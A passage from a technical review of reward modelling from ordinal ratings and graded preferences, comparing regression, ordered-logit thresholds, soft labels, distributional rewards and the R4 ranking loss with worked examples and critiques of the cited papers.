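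A simulated teacher produced all of these ratings, using boundaries on the true reward that Wu and colleagues set by hand for each task. Each class number is therefore a coarse measurement of the true return, and if the boundaries are evenly spaced, the distances between the numbers reflect differences in return. This is close to the best case for regression. A person's "neutral" has no such link to a known quantity, so the experiments don't show whether the regression term would help with human ratings.

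### When the numbers choose the policy

Regression assumes that the distances between labels are meaningful and, with the usual coding, equal. These distances can determine whether training favours a reliable policy or a risky one. Suppose policy A always earns "neutral", while policy B earns "bad" 60% of the time and "good" 40% of the time. If "bad", "neutral" and "good" are coded as 0, 1 and 2, A has an expected return of 1 and B has 0.8, so training favours A. If the same ratings are coded as 0, 1 and 5, A still has 1 but B has 2, so training favours B.

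This choice depends only on where "neutral" falls between "bad" and "good". If "bad" is 0, the two policies tie when B's share of "good" ratings equals the value of "neutral" divided by the value of "good". The table applies this rule to both codings and to Wu and colleagues' regression targets, ignoring their cross-entropy term.

| Values of bad, neutral, good | Return of A | Return of B | Share of "good" at which B ties with A |
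|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 0, 1, 5 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 0, 0.41, 0.69 (one step) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 0, 3.26, 3.93 (50 steps) | 3.26 | 1.57 | 83% |

The same problem can arise with language models. On the HelpSteer2 scale, a policy that gives perfect answers 95% of the time and useless ones 5% of the time has an average helpfulness of 3.8, while a policy whose answers are always "mostly helpful" gets 3. Ranking the first policy higher may be right for film recommendations and wrong for medical advice, but the scale puts the same distance between a useless answer (0) and a perfect one (4) in both cases.

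A different loss can avoid assigning the numbers by hand, for example by learning thresholds between the classes. But the order of the labels alone still does not determine the choice between A and B, because reward models with either set of values fit every label. Kharyal and colleagues prove a general version of this for their ranking loss. With noise-free ratings and exact ranks, its solutions are all the reward models that preserve the order of the classes, and no other loss can narrow that set without a further assumption.

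Another response is to stop maximising an expected sum. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, object that averaging lets several cured patients make up for one death. They score an action by the probability that its outcome beats the outcome of an alternative, with ties counting half. A beats B with probability 0.6 under any coding that keeps the order. A would still win if "good" were a thousand times better than "neutral", so the rule does not account for the stakes even when they are known. Weng, in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, considers comparing quantiles of the outcomes. At the median, A gives "neutral" and B gives "bad", so A wins. At the 75th percentile, B gives "good" and wins. The experimenter therefore has to choose a quantile instead of distances, which is also a decision about risk.

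### The case for regression

Some assumption about distances is unavoidable, but regression at least makes its assumption easy to see and change. It needs no class boundaries, no normalisation across the batch and no noise constant k. An experimenter who thinks a useless answer is far worse than a mediocre one can change the numbers and train again.

Regression also keeps the absolute level of a rating, whereas a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed meaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predicted scores typically stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the written descriptions, so a developer can, for example, discard every training example that scores below 3.

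Ratings from several people are easy to combine. If three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 4, the sum of squared errors for a prediction ŷ is 3(ŷ − 3)² + 2. The 2 doesn't depend on ŷ, so training on the average rating gives the same result as training on the three ratings separately. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, averaging three ratings also cuts the typical error by about 42%.

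Some evidence suggests that the distances between ratings carry information. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored two answers to a prompt and then said how strongly they preferred one of them, from "slightly better" to "much better". The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. However, the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, which probably made the judgements more consistent. The correlation also pools all one-point differences, so it doesn't show that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. A direct test would compare the strength of preference in pairs scored 0 and 1 with that in pairs scored 3 and 4.

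## Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

Regression requires someone to choose the distances between rating classes. Ordinal regression, a family of statistical methods for ordered categories, learns these distances from the data. The reward model still gives each item one score, but the thresholds that divide the scores into classes are now parameters, which training adjusts together with the reward model.

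### The ordered logit

The most common version is the ordered logit. Let s be an item's score, which is the predicted return of a clip or the reward of a language model's answer, and let logistic(x) stand for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The model is

P(class at most j) = logistic(θⱼ − s)

where θⱼ is the threshold between class j and class j + 1. With three classes there are two thresholds. Suppose they are −1 and 1, and a clip has a score of 0.5. The probability of "bad" is logistic(−1.5), or 0.18. The probability of "bad" or "neutral" is logistic(0.5), or 0.62, which leaves 0.44 for "neutral" alone and 0.38 for "good".

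The formula describes a rater who perceives the score with some random error and reports the class in which the perceived score falls. Errors with a logistic distribution give the ordered logit, and errors with a normal distribution give the ordered probit. The formula fixes the spread of the errors, so scores and thresholds are in units of the rater's noise. It needs no separate noise constant like RbRL's k, because a noisier rater leads to scores and thresholds that are closer together.

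The learned distance between two classes is large if raters rarely confuse them and small if they often do. A rater might tell a slow walk from a brisk one without error but hardly care which she sees. The learned distance between the two will then be large, and a policy will be trained as if the difference were important. Ordinal regression replaces the experimenter's guess about distances with a measurement of how easily people tell the classes apart, which may differ from how much better one class is than another.

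In the ordered logit, a narrow class may not be the most probable label at any score. With three classes, this happens to the middle one when its interval is narrower than 2 log 2, about 1.39. In RbRL, by contrast, a middle class is always the most probable when the score is at the centre of its interval, however wide the neighbouring intervals are.

### Which losses grow with the error

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy (which statisticians call the negative log-likelihood), as in RbRL. For the clip above, this loss is 1.70 if the rater said "bad", 0.82 if "neutral" and 0.97 if "good".

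*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives that Rennie and Srebro proposed in 2005. Both directly penalise a score for being on the wrong side of a threshold. With a logistic penalty, the penalty for each threshold is −log logistic(d), where d is the signed distance between the score and the threshold, positive when the score is on the correct side. The immediate-threshold loss adds up the penalties for the thresholds next to the rated class, while the all-threshold loss adds up the penalties for every threshold on the scale.

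The table compares the losses for a clip that the rater put in class 3, the second best of five. The thresholds are at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Score | Interval that contains it | Negative log-likelihood | Immediate-threshold | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | class 0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| −2 | class 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 0 | class 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | class 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | class 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

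All three grow with the size of the error. Afsharrad and colleagues write that the immediate-threshold loss treats all misclassifications equally, but this isn't true of the logistic version. In fact, that version is almost the same as the negative log-likelihood. For a middle class whose interval has width w, a little algebra gives

negative log-likelihood = immediate-threshold loss − log(1 − exp(−w))

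and for the top and bottom classes the two losses are identical. The extra term does not contain the score, so with the thresholds held fixed, both losses push the reward model in exactly the same way. The term only keeps neighbouring thresholds apart, because it becomes very large as w approaches zero. Afsharrad and colleagues left the immediate-threshold loss out of their experiments because Rennie and Srebro had found it inferior to the all-threshold loss, yet they kept its near twin.

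The derivative of the all-threshold loss with respect to the score is the expected class number under the ordered logit minus the rated class number. When the rated class is 3 and the score is −4, the expected class number is 0.32, so the derivative is −2.68. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood, by contrast, stays between −1 and 1 and is nearly the same at −4 as at −2. The all-threshold loss therefore penalizes an error according to how many classes it crosses, which Wu and colleagues found that cross-entropy does not do. The drawback is that one careless "bad" rating of an excellent clip affects the reward model more.

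Like RbRL's loss, both losses pull the clips in a middle class together, and they push clips in the top class upwards without limit. If half the raters call a clip "bad" and half call it "good", it goes to the centre of the "neutral" interval, wherever the thresholds are, whereas with regression its place depends on how the experimenter numbers the classes.

### Learned thresholds and counted boundaries

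RbRL recalculates its class boundaries from the number of clips in each class. In the ordered logit, the counts affect the thresholds only through the loss. If a new reward model gives every clip a score of 0, and 60% of the labels are "bad", 30% "neutral" and 10% "good", the loss is lowest with thresholds of 0.41 and 2.20, where the predicted probabilities match those percentages. As the scores begin to separate good clips from bad ones, the thresholds move to the values that best fit the labels.

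Because thresholds persist from one training batch to the next, an unusual batch shifts them only slightly. A batch in which every clip is "bad" also causes less trouble than in RbRL, because training can bring the loss close to zero by lowering the scores and raising the bottom threshold, which RbRL's normalisation prevents. If no clips are rated "neutral", the bad clips push the lower threshold up and the good clips push the upper one down until they meet. The probability of "neutral" is then zero, whereas in RbRL it always stays above zero.

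### Ratings of single items

The ordered logit doesn't require comparisons, so it applies directly to ratings of a single clip or answer. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) uses it to learn which gaits people find comfortable in a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. After trying a gait, the wearer puts it in an ordered class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good" and may also say whether it was better than the previous gait. The method fits one utility function to both kinds of answer, using the ordered logit for the ratings and a logistic model of the difference in utility for the preferences. The preferences can separate two gaits in the same class, which the ratings alone cannot do.

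Li and colleagues model the utility with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar gaits have similar utilities and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They fix the thresholds in advance because estimating them during learning can be very expensive to compute. They also have a practical use for the lowest threshold. Gaits below it are ones that feel unsafe or uncomfortable, so the algorithm tries only gaits for which

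predicted utility + λ × standard deviation > lowest threshold

A negative λ makes the rule cautious. At λ = −0.45, the rule allows a gait predicted to be 0.2 above the threshold if the standard deviation is 0.3 but not if it is 0.6. Pairwise preferences alone could not support this rule because they don't show where the threshold for acceptable gaits is.

In simulations with five classes, this caution reduced the number of visits to bad gaits. Within the acceptable region, the algorithm predicted preferences about as well as a version that could try any gait, and ratings slightly better. When it predicted a rating wrongly, it was usually off by one class. Li and colleagues also simulated noisy users, making ratings noisier than preferences because ratings rely more on memory. They then tested the method on three non-disabled wearers, varying step length, step duration and two pelvis angles,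 and found both shared and individual preferences. This test shows that the approach can work with human ratings, but three wearers are too few to show how much the ordered logit contributes.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) covers such ratings along with several other kinds of feedback for robots, including a slider for showing how much a person prefers one trajectory to another. Annotators of language-model answers often make the same kind of judgement by choosing a phrase such as "slightly better". The ordered logit can also model these graded comparisons if the score is the difference between two rewards.

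### Earlier ways to use the strength of a preference

Before Afsharrad and colleagues applied ordinal regression to graded comparisons, developers had adapted the Bradley-Terry loss in several ways. If Δ is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, the ordinary loss is −log logistic(Δ), whether the annotator called the preferred answer slightly or significantly better.

Margin Bradley-Terry, which Meta used for its Llama 2 models in 2023, subtracts a margin from Δ before calculating the loss. One set of margins was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Scaled Bradley-Terry, from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. The soft-label version, which Apple's researchers used in 2024, converts the strength to a probability, for example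 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.75 for "slightly better". It then uses that probability to weight the average of the losses for the two possible preferences.

The table gives the losses at Δ = 1. The ordered logit losses use assumed thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Loss | "Slightly better" | "Significantly better" | Best Δ for "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 | no limit |
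| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | no limit |
| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | no limit |
| Soft label | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| Ordered logit | 1.41 | 2.13 | 1.00 |

As the last column shows, training with a margin or a scaling factor keeps pushing the scores of two answers apart, even when the annotator said that one was only slightly better. It pushes harder for stronger preferences but sets no upper limit on the difference. Soft labels and the ordered logit instead reduce a difference that is too large for the label.

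Afsharrad and colleagues rightly object that someone has to set these devices' numbers by hand. Their other objection, that the devices have no underlying model of how people choose a label, goes too far. The margin loss is the negative logarithm of logistic(Δ − m), which in an ordered logit is the probability of a preference at least as strong as the label whose lower threshold is m. Using margin Bradley-Terry therefore means treating "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". The two readings are the same for the strongest label, which is why both losses in the table are 2.13. Soft labels also have an underlying model, which Liu and colleagues worked out and which appears below.

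### Seven levels and six thresholds

In the data that Afsharrad and colleagues used, annotators choose among seven levels separated by six thresholds, from −3 ("significantly worse") through 0 (about equal) to 3 ("significantly better"). With the thresholds in the example above and a reward difference of 1, the probabilities from the lowest level to the highest are 0.02, 0.06, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.12. The difference falls in the interval for level 1, but level 2 is slightly more probable because its interval is wider. Choosing the level whose interval contains the difference can therefore predict a different label from choosing the most probable level, although Afsharrad and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

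To keep the thresholds in order during training, the method learns the lowest one and the logarithm of each gap, so that every gap stays positive. It can learn six free thresholds, or learn three and mirror them around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if people's judgements are symmetric, so that A is "better" than B as often as B is "worse" than A at the same reward difference, then the thresholds of an ordered logit must be symmetric too. They suggest free thresholds when people are more reluctant to praise than to criticise. However, "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" express the same judgement of the same pair, so any asymmetry has to come from the order or the wording in which annotators see the answers.

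Another theorem shows that if the model puts every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss on every example. The loss approaches zero as that number grows. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, a pair labelled "about equal" with a reward difference of 0 has a loss of 0.77. Doubling the thresholds lowers the loss to 0.27, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.01. There is therefore no finite best solution, and training can increase the rewards forever without changing any ranking. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has the same problem when the model orders every pair correctly.

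The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Keeping the thresholds small also limits the rewards, because the two have to match in scale. The thresholds kept growing in training runs without this term but settled with λ at 0.1 or 1. The best λ varied between models and datasets, from 0.1 to 5, so it still has to be tuned, although one constant is easier to manage than a separate margin for each level. At λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps, and Afsharrad and colleagues excluded model versions saved during those jumps because they produced less reliable rewards.

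### How well the learned thresholds work

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Zephyr) on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and a similar benchmark, RM-Bench. The table averages the accuracies they report and counts how many of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark each method came first in.

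| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | First place, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| All-threshold loss | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best averages, but it beats the best older method by only 1 point on RM-Bench and 1.7 on RewardBench. Results for individual models vary much more. On RewardBench with HelpSteer2 data, it leads by 4 points with Llama but ties for last with Zephyr. The other two ordinal methods do worse on average than margins or scaling, so learning the thresholds isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

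The gap between symmetric and free thresholds is hard to explain. Free thresholds can take symmetric values, and they add only three parameters to a model with billions, yet they did more than 3 points worse on average. Perhaps training is less stable with free thresholds. They can also account for part of the preference if the better answer usually comes first in the data. The gap could also be due to chance, because Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed.

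Afsharrad and colleagues tested the effect of noisy labels by moving a share of them one level up or down at random, training again on HelpSteer2 with Llama, and measuring accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with three quarters of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. More noise should not improve accuracy, so differences of 3 or 4 points between single runs may be due to chance. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing this noise as a systematic bias, but the shifts go in both directions equally often. A simpler explanation seems to be that a shift of one level can never turn "A is better" into "B is better". Replacing half of the labels with completely random ones did more harm, reducing accuracy to 75.7%.

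The clearest gains are in predicting the strength of a preference. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric model with Llama predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues froze reward models trained with the older losses and then fitted thresholds. The best of these predicted the exact level for 16.1% of the pairs and came within one level for 48.7%.

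That comparison exaggerates the benefit of learning everything together. The frozen model with scaled losses was exactly right 10.9% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing uniformly among seven levels. This is probably because Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the frozen models' thresholds on the same examples they had used to train those models. Reward differences tend to be larger on examples a model has already learned, so thresholds that suit those examples are too far apart for new ones. Fitting them on separate data would have been a fairer test. Joint training was also more accurate on the training examples, with 60.2% exactly right against 29.2%, so some of its advantage is probably real.

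Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their model's errors on RewardBench with those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 433 to 282, and the average reward difference in those pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which they present as an 87% reduction in error severity. However, the units of a reward are arbitrary. Dividing every Bradley-Terry reward by 7.6 would shrink that model's average error to the same 0.50 without correcting any ranking, and the penalty on the thresholds shrinks rewards in the same way. A better measure would divide the size of the errors by the typical reward difference in correctly ordered pairs.

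### Labels as shares of a crowd

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) justify soft labels statistically. They code each graded label as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie, and assume that for any pair of answers, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, referring to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was one pound off.

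Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. If the only labels are 0 and 1, annotators should give A a 1 in 80% of cases. With ties allowed, one pattern that satisfies the assumption is a 1 in 60% of cases and a tie in 40%, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The average soft-label loss is the same either way, so unlimited data would lead to the same reward model. But the variance of the labels falls from 0.16 to 0.06, which helps when data are limited. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded labels never give a higher Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a set of models can fit pure noise) than binary labels, so the guarantee against overfitting is at least as strong.

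People don't naturally report population shares. Everyone might agree that an answer with one typing error is slightly worse than the same answer without it. Then 100% of people prefer the clean answer, but the label is "slightly better", which soft labels might code as 0.75. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. This makes it more plausible that labels report population shares, but annotators must then judge other people's opinions, which is harder than judging the answers. An ordered logit can handle the typing error without new instructions, because widely spaced thresholds let it predict the label "slightly better" with near certainty.

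To test the effect of finer labels, Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They turned its scores into probabilities, sampled labels that satisfied their assumption, and trained two small language models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The table shows average accuracy over five runs. Held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs.

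| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs, the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. On RewardBench, adding ties raised the score by more than 3 points, and going from three levels to five added less than 1. The 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so finer labels may have helped partly by conveying more of its judgement on this kind of test. Because the labels satisfied the assumption by construction, the experiment can't show whether human labels would bring the same gain.

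In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. When half the pairs were ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about 1 point for Llama and 2 for Gemma. RewardBench scores showed no clear pattern, as Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%. Both models failed when all the pairs were ties, since giving every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly. Ties most clearly improved the size of the reward differences. Without ties, Gemma's cross-entropy against the large model's probabilities was 6.48, which means it was extremely confident in some wrong predictions. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy was 0.60.

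Liu and colleagues considered Rao and Kupper's (1967) model of ties but rejected it because it has a constant to tune and would need more constants for five levels. That model is an ordered logit with three levels and symmetric thresholds at ±log λ, where λ is the constant. Afsharrad and colleagues extend it to any number of levels and learn the constants from the data, which answers much of the objection.

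### Predicting a distribution over quality scores

A reward model can also output a probability for each ordered class. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces a model that does this for scores from 1 to 9, given a prompt and an answer. It needs no new output layer because it uses the probabilities that the language model already assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as the next token.

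The training data are ordinary comparisons. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer is higher than a score drawn for the other. Suppose the scale runs only from 1 to 3, and the preferred answer has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three scores, while the other has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred answer's score is higher with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, so the loss is 0.46. On the full scale, training moves probability towards 9 for preferred answers and towards 1 for rejected ones.

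Unlike a single number, a distribution over scores can show that a model is unsure or that people disagree. Training a policy still requires a single reward for each answer, so the method uses the average score, which in the example is 2.5 for the preferred answer and 1.7 for the other. Like regression, averaging treats the steps between scores from 1 to 9 as equal. Using the most probable score avoids that assumption, but it produces many ties and reduced results by 8.7% to 17.5%.

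Comparisons alone don't tie a score of 7 to any particular quality, so the method has an optional stage that adds the labels "good" (scores 7 to 9), "normal" (4 to 6) and "bad" (1 to 3). If training rewarded only scores in the correct range, raising a "good" answer's score from 7 to 9 would earn no extra reward. The method therefore widens the set of score pairs that count as correct, so that training again rewards separating the preferred answer from the rejected one.

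With the same 32-billion-parameter language model, the distribution did 1.1% to 2.1% better than a Bradley-Terry loss across the benchmarks. The quality labels raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points at all four model sizes on a benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong, but on RewardBench they lowered it at every size, by as much as 2.4 points. The paper suggests that the labels may be responsible, because an AI system produced most of them and people made only simple corrections.

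A test on role-playing conversations used more carefully annotated quality labels. Averaged over four measures of accuracy, the distribution model scored 64.3% without the labels and 65.4% with them, compared with 64.2% for a Bradley-Terry model with margins. When the training data also included general comparisons without quality labels, the distribution model scored 68.1% without the role-playing labels and 70.2% with them, compared with 67.9% for the margin model. In both cases, nearly all of the advantage over margins came from the quality labels rather than from predicting a distribution.

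## A loss that fits the order of the classes

Cross-entropy, regression and the ordered logit all assign each rating class a value or a range of values of the predicted return. R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, instead uses the ratings only to decide which trajectories should score higher than others. Its loss, the ranking mean squared error (rMSE), compares the order of the predicted returns with the order of the classes.

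### One trajectory from each class

With n rating classes, the calculation has four steps.

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each class.
2. Calculate the predicted return of each.
3. Rank the returns from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest.
4. Average the squared differences between the ranks and the class numbers:

L = (1/n) Σ (rank − c)²

Each draw contains one trajectory of each class, so a reward model that puts them in the right order gives every trajectory a rank equal to its class number. Suppose three trajectories have classes 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns have ranks 0, 2 and 1. The reward model has ranked the "good" trajectory highest but reversed the other two. The squared differences between class and rank are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is 2/3.

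R4 averages the loss over 64 random draws at every update. A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased gradient, although Kharyal and colleagues write that it can be biased. Averaging 64 draws cuts the typical noise by a factor of eight.

The loss is a familiar statistic in another form. Spearman's rank correlation ρ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and

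ρ = 1 − 6L / (n² − 1)

In the example, ρ is 1 − 6 × (2/3) / 8 = 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the rank correlation between predicted returns and ratings.

A little algebra, which Kharyal and colleagues do not give, turns the loss into a count of misordered pairs:

L = (2/n) × (sum, over the misordered pairs in the draw, of the difference between their class numbers)

The example has one misordered pair, whose classes are one step apart, so the result is again 2/3. With five classes, swapping two neighbours gives a penalty of 0.4, while swapping the best and the worst gives 6.4. So the penalty depends on how many classes an error spans, whereas RbRL's penalty depends on the distance in predicted return.

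### Soft ranks

Ordinary ranks don't work for training by gradient descent. A small change in a return leaves its rank unchanged unless the return passes another one, in which case the rank jumps, so the rank's derivative is either zero or undefined. R4 instead uses the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*.

Three items have six possible rankings, which can be treated as points in space. These points are the corners of a regular hexagon, the permutahedron for three items. The soft ranks are the point of the hexagon closest to the returns after they are divided by a smoothing strength ε. This point is a corner if the returns are far apart and lies between corners if some are close together.

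The calculation itself needs no geometry. Here it is for returns of 0, 0.4 and 2, with ε = 1.

1. Sort the returns and divide them by ε, which gives 0, 0.4 and 2.
2. Subtract the ordinary ranks 0, 1 and 2, which leaves 0, −0.6 and 0.
3. Wherever a number is smaller than the one before it, replace both with their average, and repeat until the numbers never fall. This gives −0.3, −0.3 and 0.
4. Subtract these from the numbers in step 1. The soft ranks are 0.3, 0.7 and 2.

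If the three trajectories are rated "bad", "neutral" and "good" in that order, the loss is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. The loss is above zero even though the returns are in the right order, because the first two are closer together than ε. The soft ranks always have the same sum as ordinary ranks, and they never reverse the order of the returns.

Blondel and colleagues had used squared error on soft ranks as a training loss, which they called a differentiable Spearman coefficient. R4 adds a way to build the target rankings from ratings. Blondel and colleagues trained linear models on 21 datasets in which each example came with a full ranking of a set of labels, and compared soft ranks with plain squared error between the scores and the target ranks. Soft ranks gave a higher rank correlation on 15 datasets, a similar one on four and a lower one on two. The largest gain was from 0.70 to 0.77.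 This is some evidence that ranking the outputs first works better than regressing on the class numbers directly, although ratings contain less information than full rankings.

### What the smoothing strength controls

Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks equal ordinary ranks when neighbouring returns differ by at least ε. A draw therefore has zero loss exactly when its returns are in the right order and each is at least ε above the one below. Kharyal and colleagues set ε to 1.

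The six clips from the earlier sections, with predicted returns of −3, −2, 0, 3, 5 and 7, meet this condition if the rater called the first two "bad", the next three "neutral" and the last one "good". All six ways to draw one clip per class have zero loss. For the same clips and labels, regression has a loss of 59 and RbRL, at k = 10, a loss of 1.70.

With two classes, the loss has a simple formula. If g is the return of the "good" clip minus that of the "bad" one, then for g between −ε and ε

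L = (1 − g/ε)² / 4

Outside that range, the loss is 0 when the order is right and 1 when it is wrong. The table compares this loss at ε = 1 with the Bradley-Terry loss for the same pair.

| g | rMSE | Derivative of rMSE | Bradley-Terry loss | Derivative of Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| −0.5 | 0.56 | −0.75 | 0.97 | −0.62 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
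| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The first row shows a weakness that Kharyal and colleagues do not discuss. When a pair is badly misordered, the soft ranks are exact, so the loss is high but has zero gradient and cannot guide training. The same can happen with the six clips. If the rater had called the clip at −2 "neutral" and the clip at 0 "bad", one of the six draws would have a loss of 2/3 and the average loss would be 0.11, but its derivative with respect to every return would be zero. With ε = 5, the two clips get soft ranks of 0.3 and 0.7 in that draw, and training can reverse their order.

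A larger ε makes the loss easier to optimise but requires larger gaps between returns. As ε grows without limit, all the soft ranks approach the middle rank, and the loss becomes the same for good and bad orders. Only the ratio of the returns to ε matters, so a reward model that can freely scale its outputs can adapt to any ε. In their online experiments, Kharyal and colleagues limited the scale by keeping each reward between −1 and 1 and penalising its square. This reduces the chance of badly misordered pairs for which the loss is flat. ε does not seem to need careful tuning, since 83% of their runs on one pendulum task with ε between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful policy.

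An older soft-rank method calculates an item's rank by counting the items it beats, but replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a logistic function, so the derivative never quite reaches zero. This takes more operations on long lists, but R4 ranks only as many trajectories as there are classes, so the difference in speed should matter little. In an image-classification test by Blondel and colleagues with lists of 100, the older method trained faster than theirs (16 hours against 21) because it ran efficiently on a graphics processor. It was no more accurate than cross-entropy, though, while their method was slightly more accurate. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) adds a version of the permutahedron ranks without kinks, but it cannot use the same fast algorithm.

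### What the loss no longer needs

One of the three advantages Kharyal and colleagues claim over RbRL is that rMSE needs no class boundaries. They count the boundaries among RbRL's hyperparameters, but White and colleagues calculate them from the ratings, so in practice an experimenter no longer has to choose the noise constant k but does have to choose ε. rMSE also removes the normalisation, which is more useful because each clip's loss no longer depends on the highest and lowest returns in the batch.

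Another advantage is that rMSE does not force the clips of a class together. RbRL can lower its loss on the six clips by moving the three neutral ones to the same return, while rMSE is already at zero and leaves them alone. This holds only once the classes are at least ε apart. If all the returns in a draw lie close together, step 3 of the calculation averages all the numbers, and the soft rank becomes

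soft rank = (return − mean return of the draw) / ε + (n − 1) / 2

In that case, rMSE is ordinary regression on the class numbers, apart from a shift, so it pulls clips of the same class together, though this effect weakens as the classes separate.

The third advantage is that the number of classes can change during training. A rater who sees something worse than anything so far can add a class at the bottom, which renumbers the other classes but keeps their order. Kharyal and colleagues used a simulated teacher that changed the classes during training. On one walking task, segments with true returns of 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 30 were in separate classes early on and in a single class later. RbRL could also recalculate its boundaries for a new set of classes, but with k fixed it would then assume a different amount of label noise.

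### The guarantee

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the solutions of rMSE are exactly the reward models that order the rated trajectories correctly. In symbols, these are the reward models for which

c(τᵢ) < c(τⱼ) implies R̂(τᵢ) < R̂(τⱼ)

for every two trajectories τᵢ and τⱼ in the data. The proof assumes that a fixed true reward produced the returns, that the labels sort those returns into bins without error, that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact.

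If a reward model orders every pair from different classes correctly, the ranks equal the class numbers in every draw, and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero in every draw, the ranks always equal the class numbers. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, so the reward model orders them correctly. The third assumption is stronger than necessary, because the argument only requires that some reward model order the rated trajectories correctly, whether or not it is the true one.

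Kharyal and colleagues call the solution set complete because it leaves out no reward that fits the labels, and minimal because it includes none that contradicts them. Both claims are correct under the assumptions, but they are not specific to rMSE, since any loss that is zero when the order is right and positive when it is wrong has the same solution set. The simplest such loss is a count of the misordered pairs from different classes. For thirty clips, ten in each of three classes, a reward model is in the solution set if it orders all 300 such pairs correctly. With exact ranks, rMSE is a weighted version of this count. The theorem is a good reason to fit the order of the classes, but not to choose squared error on ranks over other losses that do this.

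In the lay summary of their ICML 2026 paper, Kharyal and colleagues say that "no valid solution is missed or wrongly included". Here "valid" means consistent with the rated trajectories. A reward model can order all of these correctly and still give a high reward to unseen behaviour, which a policy trained on it may then adopt. The set of valid solutions also tends to be large, so training may not find the true reward even though the set contains it.

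### When the ranks are only approximate

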